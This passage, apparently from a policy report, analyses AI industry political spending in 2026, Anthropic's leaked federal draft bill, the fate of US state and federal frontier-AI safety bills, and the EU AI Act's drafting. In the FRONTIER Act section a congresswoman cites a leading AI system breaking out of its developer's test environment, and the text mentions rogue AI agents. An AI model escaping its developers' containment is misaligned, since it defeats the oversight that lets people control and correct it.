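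The AI networks spent mostly on primaries. By Sledge's count, just 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Combining AI and crypto spending also makes it look as if most AI money went to close races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of the combined money went to competitive races, but the Ohio Senate race alone took $64 million of crypto money.

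White lists 12 competitive races with a result by 4 November. AI groups had put money into nine of them, sometimes only in the primary.

| Race | AI money | Spender | November result for the spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1m for Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1m for Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
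| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Mainly Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Public First | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Leading the Future | Lost |
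| North Carolina, 1st District | $612,000 against Buckhout | Guardrails Alliance | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Public First | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | You Can Push Back | Won |

The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group, separate from the two big networks. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. A crypto billionaire funded the super PAC You Can Push Back, which campaigned mainly on AI regulation. Stan gives $4.8 million, not $4.1 million, for South Carolina. The Democrat Annie Andrews won there after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline".

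These sums come to about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the AI total. About $7.6 million of it backed the losing side in November, and $2.5 million backed the winning side. Leading the Future lost both of its races on the list, while Public First won two of its three and called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

These results don't support so strong a conclusion. Democrats won nationally, so almost anyone who spent on Republicans in close races lost, whatever their view of AI. Public First lost in Alabama, where it had also backed a Republican. Graham might have lost by more without the spending in South Carolina. No comparison separates the effect of the spending from the effect of the national result.

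Wins in safe seats are even weaker evidence that the spending worked, because the candidates would have won anyway. White describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC spreads small sums among near-certain winners, then advertises its success rate and hopes for gratitude. Candidates backed by the crypto network Fairshake won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive races. For Leading the Future, a friendly member in a safe seat who will vote on AI bills for many years may still be worth more than a candidate who might lose in a swing state. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

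### The Anthropic draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company had spent months calling for binding federal rules and had given $40 million to a group that wants stronger ones. Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

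Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

To block the model, the department would then have to ask a federal court for an order and make its own case, separate from the evaluator's findings. It would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider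 how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The model would stay available until the judge ruled against it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the model first, with court review afterwards.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft requires the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. The requirement that a risk be imminent is also a problem, because if a model could help somebody build a weapon over a year, the danger might not count until the weapon was nearly ready.

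Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or any standard to meet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. AI companies could choose and pay their evaluators, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors, but in Gujarat the state at least certified the auditors. The draft also fell short of Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which had suggested pooled funding for evaluators. The Commerce Department would never gain the power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.

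The critics' last main objection was to preemption. The draft would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, as the FRONTIER Act would, but not state laws on child safety. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. However, Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on security and on models that escape control, and in its handling of AI systems that do AI research.

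Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He explained that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, and compared the court procedure to the way the government deals with urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He agreed that the bar for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He also noted that the risk threshold came from California law and said it was probably time to revisit it.

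Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, answered that a workplace hazard is an ordinary danger, while losing control of an AI system might be permanent. Even for workplace hazards, he added, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down immediately and argue in court afterwards. He also thought the evaluator, which the developer had picked, might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

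Cimino's comparison therefore helps the draft less than he suggested. But his worry about abuse is fair, since the June export controls on Anthropic's models followed no published criteria. A short suspension with a fixed deadline for court review would address much of that worry.

It is also unclear how much the court procedure would have protected Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that it would not replace export controls. If export controls still applied, the Commerce Department could repeat what it did in June without going to court.

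Cimino promised to revise the draft's preemption wording, which he called "not precise enough". The new version would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut a model down. He repeated the company's position that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He defended including some preemption because some members of Congress won't vote for a bill without it. He promised only further discussion on blocking and thresholds.

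### How the three views fare

Anthropic funded the campaign for safety rules, and Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, funded the opposition. Both choices fit the view that such rules protect the leading companies. James Lewis, a former American diplomat, gave Earle the usual explanation for Anthropic's conduct: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." But OpenAI's president also funded the opposition, which is hard to explain on this view because OpenAI would have been well placed to comply with the rules.

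The draft fits this view worst. A company trying to keep rivals out would want expensive, demanding audits and an official who could block releases. Anthropic proposed inexpensive audits and rules that would make it hard for the government to block any developer's model. Critics could point to the threshold of 10^25 operations, which David Sacks said would cover most of Silicon Valley. But if the draft kept the financial test from Anthropic's June framework, it would cover few start-ups and place only a light burden on those.

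The view that companies gain most by weakening rules easily explains Leading the Future, and it explains the draft better than the rival view does. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) finds the same pattern earlier, when Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 in July 2024 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53.

The donations and the draft make more sense together if Anthropic wants federal rules to exist but also wants to limit how much those rules can affect it. If it only wanted weak rules, it had no reason to give $40 million to a group that campaigns for strong ones, since Leading the Future was already arguing against strong rules with other people's money.

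People who think public pressure matters most would have predicted that the money would have little effect in November, and Leading the Future's retreat to safe seats suggests that its own strategists had reached the same conclusion. Criticism also moved Anthropic within days, but only because somebody leaked the draft. A few congressional offices had already seen the text, and without the leak its wording on courts and evaluators might have reached a committee before any safety group read it. As one would expect from Culpepper's work on quiet politics, the companies had the most influence over the part that voters weren't watching.

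### Why the companies want different things

Some of the disagreement comes from how each company distributes its models. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, so an order to block one works only if it comes before release. A power to block models is therefore close to a licensing requirement for Nvidia and Mistral, which publish open-weight models, while for OpenAI and Anthropic it means a suspension they could later reverse.

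A company's customers also affect its lobbying. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and a bank or a hospital may well pay more for a model that has passed a recognised federal audit. Meta and Google deal mainly with the general public, including children, which is why online safety bills appear in their lobbying reports. A company in Meta's position can have little objection to a rule on catastrophic risk but fight hard over one on teenagers' accounts.

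Export controls on chips divide the industry more sharply. They reduce Nvidia's sales, but they also hold back Chinese laboratories, which compete with Anthropic. Anthropic lobbies for the controls on security grounds, and they would also help its business. OpenAI, which has data centres to build, has focused more of its lobbying on infrastructure.

Anthropic has another reason to fear officials. Its lobbying reports for early 2026 list a dispute with the Pentagon, which had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million the year before. Sacks, then a White House adviser, had accused it of lobbying for the previous administration's agenda. The export controls followed in June. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself after such treatment. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic now worries more about rules being enforced against it than about the government being unable to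 enforce any.

That explanation fits the draft's details, particularly the judge who owes the department no deference. It doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6 at the government's request in the same month, and its president's money went towards overriding state laws, not restraining federal officials. Personal politics may account for part of the difference, since Brockman, Andreessen and Amodei gave their own money, and their gifts may not match what their companies would have chosen.

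Spending shows how much a donor cares about an outcome, but not why. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action were about 11 times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, which is hard to dismiss as a gesture. But a company would fund a group that campaigns for regulation whether it sincerely feared a catastrophe or wanted a barrier against rivals.

The draft is more informative because the two motives would have produced different texts. A company that feared dangerous models would have made them easy to stop, and one seeking a barrier to competitors would have made the audits hard to pass. Anthropic did neither. It says the draft put the June framework into legislative language and left out some ideas that were still too new. That may account for what is missing, and a company can also contain people with different aims. But missing ideas can't explain several of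 the provisions that critics disliked most. These provisions, such as the instruction to weigh the developer's losses, protect the developer without strengthening the bill's safety duties.

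## Which AI safety bills passed in the United States, and who backed them

Companies wrote drafts and paid for campaigns, but legislators and governors decided which bills became law. Governors signed three of the four best-known state bills on frontier AI and vetoed the other. Congress has not passed a frontier safety law.

### What each view predicts

If safety rules mainly protect the leading companies, we would expect those companies to back the bills that pass and start-ups to oppose them. We would also expect the final bills to impose substantial costs on firms too small to bear them easily, and exemptions for small developers to shrink as bills move through the legislature.

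If companies gain most by weakening or blocking rules, we should expect strict bills to fail or lose their most expensive requirements before passing. We should also expect the laws that pass to require little beyond what leading firms already do. A federal law that cancelled state rules without replacing them should be especially likely to pass.

If public pressure and broad coalitions determine what becomes law, bills should pass when many groups want them and the subject is in the news, whether or not the industry objects. Proposals that threaten many groups at once should fail, however much money is behind them.

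A mild law that requires only what the leading AI companies already do is a poor test of the three views because it fits all of them. Critics who fear entrenchment can call it a barrier to rivals, critics who fear dilution can call it ineffective, and everyone else can credit the public for getting any law passed. A law that imposes new burdens on the leading companies, or an industry proposal that fails, would be a better test.

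### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to undergo yearly outside audits, report incidents within 72 hours, and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Cloud firms would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

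The bill's sponsors included two advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading laboratories. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. It is hard to explain why the leading companies and the start-ups' investors both opposed the bill if it favored the leading companies over start-ups.

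Wiener cut the bill back in August 2024, partly to meet objections from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, perjury charges for false statements, and most of the attorney general's power to sue before harm happened. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that frontier safety should be left to the federal government.

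The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it overlooked small models and ignored whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the technology trade association CCIA, gives much the same account of the veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also thought the compute threshold would go out of date, catching routine models and missing small but capable ones.

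The critics were right about the threshold, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the threshold can't be the whole reason for the veto, because the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold and exempts small developers from most of its duties. His defenders could reply that a badly placed threshold does less harm if developers above it mostly just face more paperwork.

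### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In June 2025 the group recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection, incident reports and outside checks on developers' claims. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, along those lines. The Carnegie Endowment describes a similar move away from liability and towards transparency in several states after SB 1047.

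| Subject | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Release | Banned if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | No limit |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
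| Cloud firms | Must check their largest customers' identity | No duty |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliation |
| Small developers | No exemption based on revenue | Exempt from most duties below $500 million in revenue |

SB 53 kept the duties to write, publish and report, and dropped every provision that could have delayed or stopped a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents this as a deliberate choice, since disclosure could give future policymakers the information they need. That is a reasonable argument for starting with transparency, but it doesn't explain why the outside audits were dropped, because the governor's own experts had wanted outside checks. The July 2025 version still required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed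 them before the final vote.

The penalties also shrank. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $100 million for a first violation. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. A large company would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it. OpenAI neither endorsed nor opposed it, but asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed the European code for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Although the law is mild, it came at the end of what The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* calls "a years-long lobbying battle".

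### Whether SB 53 asks for more than firms already did

Anthropic and OpenAI published safety plans in 2023, and 16 companies promised to do the same at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. SB 53 therefore mostly turned an existing promise into a legal duty. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

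The companies hadn't always kept their promises, though. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July with no safety report at first. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and to publicly explain any major change to their plan.

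The duty to follow the plan has already caused a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the plan. SB 53 lets the state's attorney general go to court over the alleged violation, which before the law would have been only a broken promise.

The duty also gives companies a reason to write vaguer plans, because a plan that commits to "appropriate" safeguards is harder to enforce than one that names specific safeguards.

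### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53 and ended up close to it. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities in June 2025. This version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it.

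In December, Hochul agreed to sign the bill only if legislators promised to amend it afterwards, as New York governors often do. The agreed version dropped the ban on release, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It kept the 72-hour deadline and added a state office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law and called for a federal one.

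The New York bill was weakened after the recorded votes, in private talks between the governor and the bill's sponsors, so legislators could still tell voters they had voted for the strict version. The revenue test also exempted smaller developers, whereas a company that wanted the rule to keep out rivals would want it to cover them.

Illinois's SB 315 keeps the duties shared by the New York and California laws and adds yearly outside audits from 2028, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The audits are the clearest new cost that any state has put on the leading developers, and their small rivals don't bear it.

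According to IAPP, the federal draft of June 2026 adopted the audits in Illinois's law and greatly expanded them. The draft would also have overridden the Illinois law.

### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill because budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes. A budget provision has to affect federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium to withhold certain broadband funds from states that kept regulating AI.

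Cruz, the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed the moratorium. Representative Jay Obernolte also backed it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, as did the unions, musicians and child-safety groups whose laws it threatened. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*, calling a ten-year ban too blunt.

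Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the moratorium to five years with some exemptions. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That count overstates the opposition, because once the moratorium was sure to lose, its supporters had no reason to go on record for it. Even Cruz voted to remove it.

President Trump tried again that autumn, urging Republicans to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that they dropped the block in December after objections from state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions. That list of opponents came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that had campaigned against the measure. But John Thune, the Republican majority leader, also called the proposal "controversial"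 and said both sides were dug in.

Later that month Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law by itself, and KPMG thought it unclear how much a state would be protected by being willing to accept federal rules in place of its own.

The moratorium failed twice in six months even though large companies and the White House backed it, which is hard to explain if companies usually get weak rules. Support from Google and Microsoft is also hard to explain if leading companies want regulation to keep rivals out, because they would then have had no reason to cancel state rules and get nothing in return.

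### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a different proposal, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws that specifically regulated AI development, but only for three years, and replaced them with federal duties. Roll Call reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have faced requirements including public safety plans, and fines of up to $1 million a day.

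The draft would have displaced more than the three frontier laws. A document from Trahan's office listed among the affected laws a California law that makes developers describe their training data, and part of another on watermarks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft also included existing bipartisan bills on cybersecurity, AI education, fraud and whistleblowers. Including other members' bills can win their votes, but it gives more people something to object to.

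House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). ARI was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her not to ban state AI laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. The Institute for Law & AI described the draft as a compromise that "everyone hates".

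### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, the same six members, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It kept only the frontier part of the June draft. Its preemption was narrower and would probably spare California's training-data law, but the summary published by Rep. Trahan's office gives no expiry date for it.

In other respects the bill was stricter than the draft. It added continuous monitoring of the largest developers and the power to suspend a dangerous model, changes close to what the Institute for Law & AI had asked for.

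All developers with a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Developers in the middle and top tiers would also need a safety plan and a yearly audit, and those in the top tier would need an evaluator as well. A laboratory that sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, because the middle tier requires revenue above $50 million.

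The sponsors said they wanted to spare small companies and avoid fifty sets of rules. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill covered only the "handful of companies" with the most powerful models, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving it. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week. Their statements appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

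Three provisions would help developers more than a quick reading suggests. The new official in charge could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. As training gets more efficient, capable developers could therefore fall below the 10^26 compute threshold, and the official could not lower it to cover them again.

According to the summary, the suspension power would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. If the courts read that strictly, the Commerce Department could not cite such a risk to repeat its June export controls on Anthropic's models. Developers would get a published procedure, a hearing and a deadline instead of improvised orders. That protection could benefit them considerably, and it may also be fair.

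The third is the standard that evaluators would apply. A developer's precautions would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. For example, a hypothetical model might have expected benefits of $20 billion and a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. If the evaluator multiplied the chance by the damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion and the model would pass. The developer and its customers would get most of the benefits, while other people could suffer most of the harm.

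The House sent the bill to two committees in July and had taken no further action by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its standing with safety groups still improved. They had attacked Obernolte and Trahan's draft in June, but in October they judged Anthropic's leaked draft too weak compared with the FRONTIER Act.

### The Senate bills

The Senate's main effort in 2026 was a negotiation among Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, and would let companies challenge a block in court. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, wrote that the main argument was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz described a narrower aim of dealing with biological and nuclear threats.

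Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns in early September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still thought the talks were the most likely route to a law that year. By 29 September they had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a bill before the election.

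Other senators tried to bypass the talks. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The request failed (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried the same shortcut for a different bill on 29 September, but Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

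We can't tell from one objection how many senators would have voted yes. Democrats generally wanted stronger rules, but both parties were split, with members of each "all over the map" (Touchberry, 2026, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*).

### The White House accord

At the White House on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary accord, which includes promises of internal controls and outside auditors. Ten days earlier, Trump had promised that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry.

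California removed the requirement for outside auditors, which trade groups had resisted, from its bill. The companies accepted outside auditors in the accord only after Illinois had made them compulsory, which makes the concession look smaller. Auditors also have less power under a voluntary accord, because a company can end the arrangement without breaking the law.

The administration has since built on the accord without asking for legislation. It created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which should be around the end of January 2027. Federal agencies also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission took the only compulsory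 step, using existing consumer-protection law to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents.

### The position after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act and the other pending federal bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as head of the Senate Commerce Committee. But ending debate on most bills takes 60 senators, four more than Democrats will have, so they would need Republican votes even if the president did not veto the bill.

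On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position on the committee, according to Lau and colleagues, so the vote gives little indication of where Senate Democrats stand on it.

Preemption now looks less likely. Democratic majorities have little reason to override state laws that mostly come from their own party unless they get a strong federal standard in return, and Trump has little reason to sign one. As long as Congress does not preempt them, the three state laws stay in force. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to meet the strictest common standard everywhere they operate. Those companies would then follow the Illinois rules nationwide from 2028, although Congress never voted for them.

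Governors matter more as a result. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30. All three frontier AI laws came from states where Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers.

### The cases compared

| Case | Main duties | Who would pay | For and against | Change in the text | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Audits, shutdown ability, limits on release | Developers of models costing over $100m; cloud firms | For: safety groups, actors' union, Musk. Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors | Lost the new agency and most lawsuits before harm | Newsom vetoed it |
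| SB 53 | Safety plan, incident reports | Mostly developers with over $500m revenue | For: safety groups, Anthropic. Against: trade groups | Lost audits | Law |
| RAISE Act | Safety plan, incident reports | Developers with over $500m revenue | For: safety groups. Against: trade groups | Lost the limit on release; smaller fines | Law |
| SB 315 | Safety plan, incident reports, audits | Developers with over $500m revenue, for the heavier duties | For: Democratic legislature and governor | Added audits to the earlier states' model | Law |
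| 2025 moratorium | None; it stopped state rules | People relying on state AI laws | For: Cruz, White House, large technology firms. Against: states, unions, Anthropic | Ten years became five | Senate removed it |
| Great American AI Act | Safety plan, audits twice a year | Developers with over $500m revenue | For: six sponsors. Against: industry, unions, safety groups | Frontier part became the FRONTIER Act | Replaced |
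| FRONTIER Act | Plan, audits, licensed evaluators, suspension orders | Three tiers by revenue and spending | For: the same six sponsors | Stricter duties and narrower preemption than the draft | In committee |
| Senate talks | Duty of care, power to block models | The most advanced developers | For: Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar in part. Critical: Cantwell | No published text | Stalled |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditors | Six signatories | For: Trump and the six companies | Not a bill | Signed, voluntary |

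The next table scores the three views against these results. The scores are judgements based on the outcome and the final text, and the two House bills count as one case.

| Case | Rules protect the leaders | Companies weaken or block rules | Public pressure decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Against | Fits | Against |
| SB 53 | Partly | Fits | Partly |
| RAISE Act | Partly | Fits | Partly |
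| SB 315 | Against | Against | Fits |
| 2025 moratorium | Against | Against | Fits |
| House bills of 2026 | Against | Partly | Partly |
| Senate talks | Unclear | Fits | Against |
| White House accord | Unclear | Fits | Partly |

The weakest explanation is that the rules protect the leading AI companies. No case fits it fully, because each law exempts small developers from its heavier duties, and the exemptions grew as the texts changed. The best evidence for it is that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act. A defender could say that the barrier will appear later, when customers start to expect audits from every developer.

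The view that companies weaken or block rules fits five cases, more than either of the other two views, but it doesn't fit the two that tested it hardest. The moratorium failed, and Illinois added a duty that costs the leading companies money. The House bill also became stricter between June and July, when lobbyists should have softened it if this view were right.

The public-pressure view explains the moratorium best, but it doesn't explain well why the Senate passed no bill in a month when rogue AI agents were in the news and most Americans thought AI was moving too fast.

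### What so few cases can show

Governors signed three of the four bills and vetoed SB 1047, which imposed the heaviest duties. That match could be chance, since a veto falling on one of the four at random would hit SB 1047 a quarter of the time. With so few bills, a standard calculation puts the true chance that a governor signs such a bill anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent.

The three laws also aren't independent evidence of what companies will accept, because New York rewrote its bill to match California's and Illinois built on both.

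Governors also affect bills they never veto. After 2024, Wiener knew what Newsom would reject, and he wrote SB 53 accordingly. Its weaker text might reflect company lobbying, but it could equally reflect Newsom's preferences or the advice of the experts he had appointed. A sponsor may drop a duty before anyone lobbies against it, leaving no visible pressure.

Party control explains only some of the results. Three laws came from three Democratic states, which suggests that party matters a great deal. But Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, and Massachusetts, which Democrats also run, had a similar bill but had not enacted it by October 2026. Some Republicans have also sought regulation. One introduced Michigan's frontier bill, and another wrote one in Utah, which did not pass after the White House opposed it. Lau and colleagues reported that Florida, a Republican state, asked a court to stop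 OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

Opponents also had an advantage in almost every case, because American lawmaking makes it easier to block a proposal than to pass one. A governor stopped SB 1047, the Senate stopped the moratorium, and a single senator stopped Warner's bill. The industry's success against SB 1047 and its opponents' success against the moratorium may therefore both owe more to procedure than to either side's strength.

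A larger sample of bills would help show who backs AI safety laws. State legislators introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted in 2025. The closest statistical study is *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), by Srinivas Parinandi, Jesse Crosson, Kai Peterson and Sinan Nadarevic. It found that economic conditions such as unemployment and inflation helped predict whether states adopted AI laws, and that Democratic legislators were more supportive of consumer protection bills. Its data predate the frontier laws, and consumer protection is a different subject from catastrophic risk.

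The 2027 state sessions will supply better evidence. Democrats have full control of six more states, so party will be less of an obstacle to frontier bills there. If companies can usually weaken what passes, the new frontier laws should look like SB 53, but if public pressure is stronger, more of them should require the outside audits that Illinois added.

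## How the European Union's AI rules changed before and after adoption

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, a year before any American state had a frontier safety law. Companies, governments and campaigners have had several chances to change the rules since, first when experts filled in the details and later when lawmakers reopened the text. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each wrote their own version, and the three institutions settled their differences in private talks known as trilogues.

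### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and hardly mentioned the models behind them. It put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Large technology companies already wanted to assess their own high-risk systems, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023). The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and selects its evidence for that purpose, but much of the evidence comes from official records that others can check.

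ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the proposal look out of date. In March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work on it, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, suggested that systems writing complex text without human oversight be classed as high-risk. Members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most of any month covered in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

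Parliament's June 2023 text dropped that idea and created separate duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build applications. Developers would have had to show they had dealt with foreseeable risks, bring in independent experts and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

Microsoft and OpenAI wanted the rules to cover applications but not the underlying technology, which would have left the duties with the businesses that deploy models. Google accepted rules only for high-risk uses of the most capable models. Microsoft asked governments to remove the independent experts from the rules and to exempt models not yet on the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set the three institutions' texts beside its own wording. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave Europe, then withdrew the threat.

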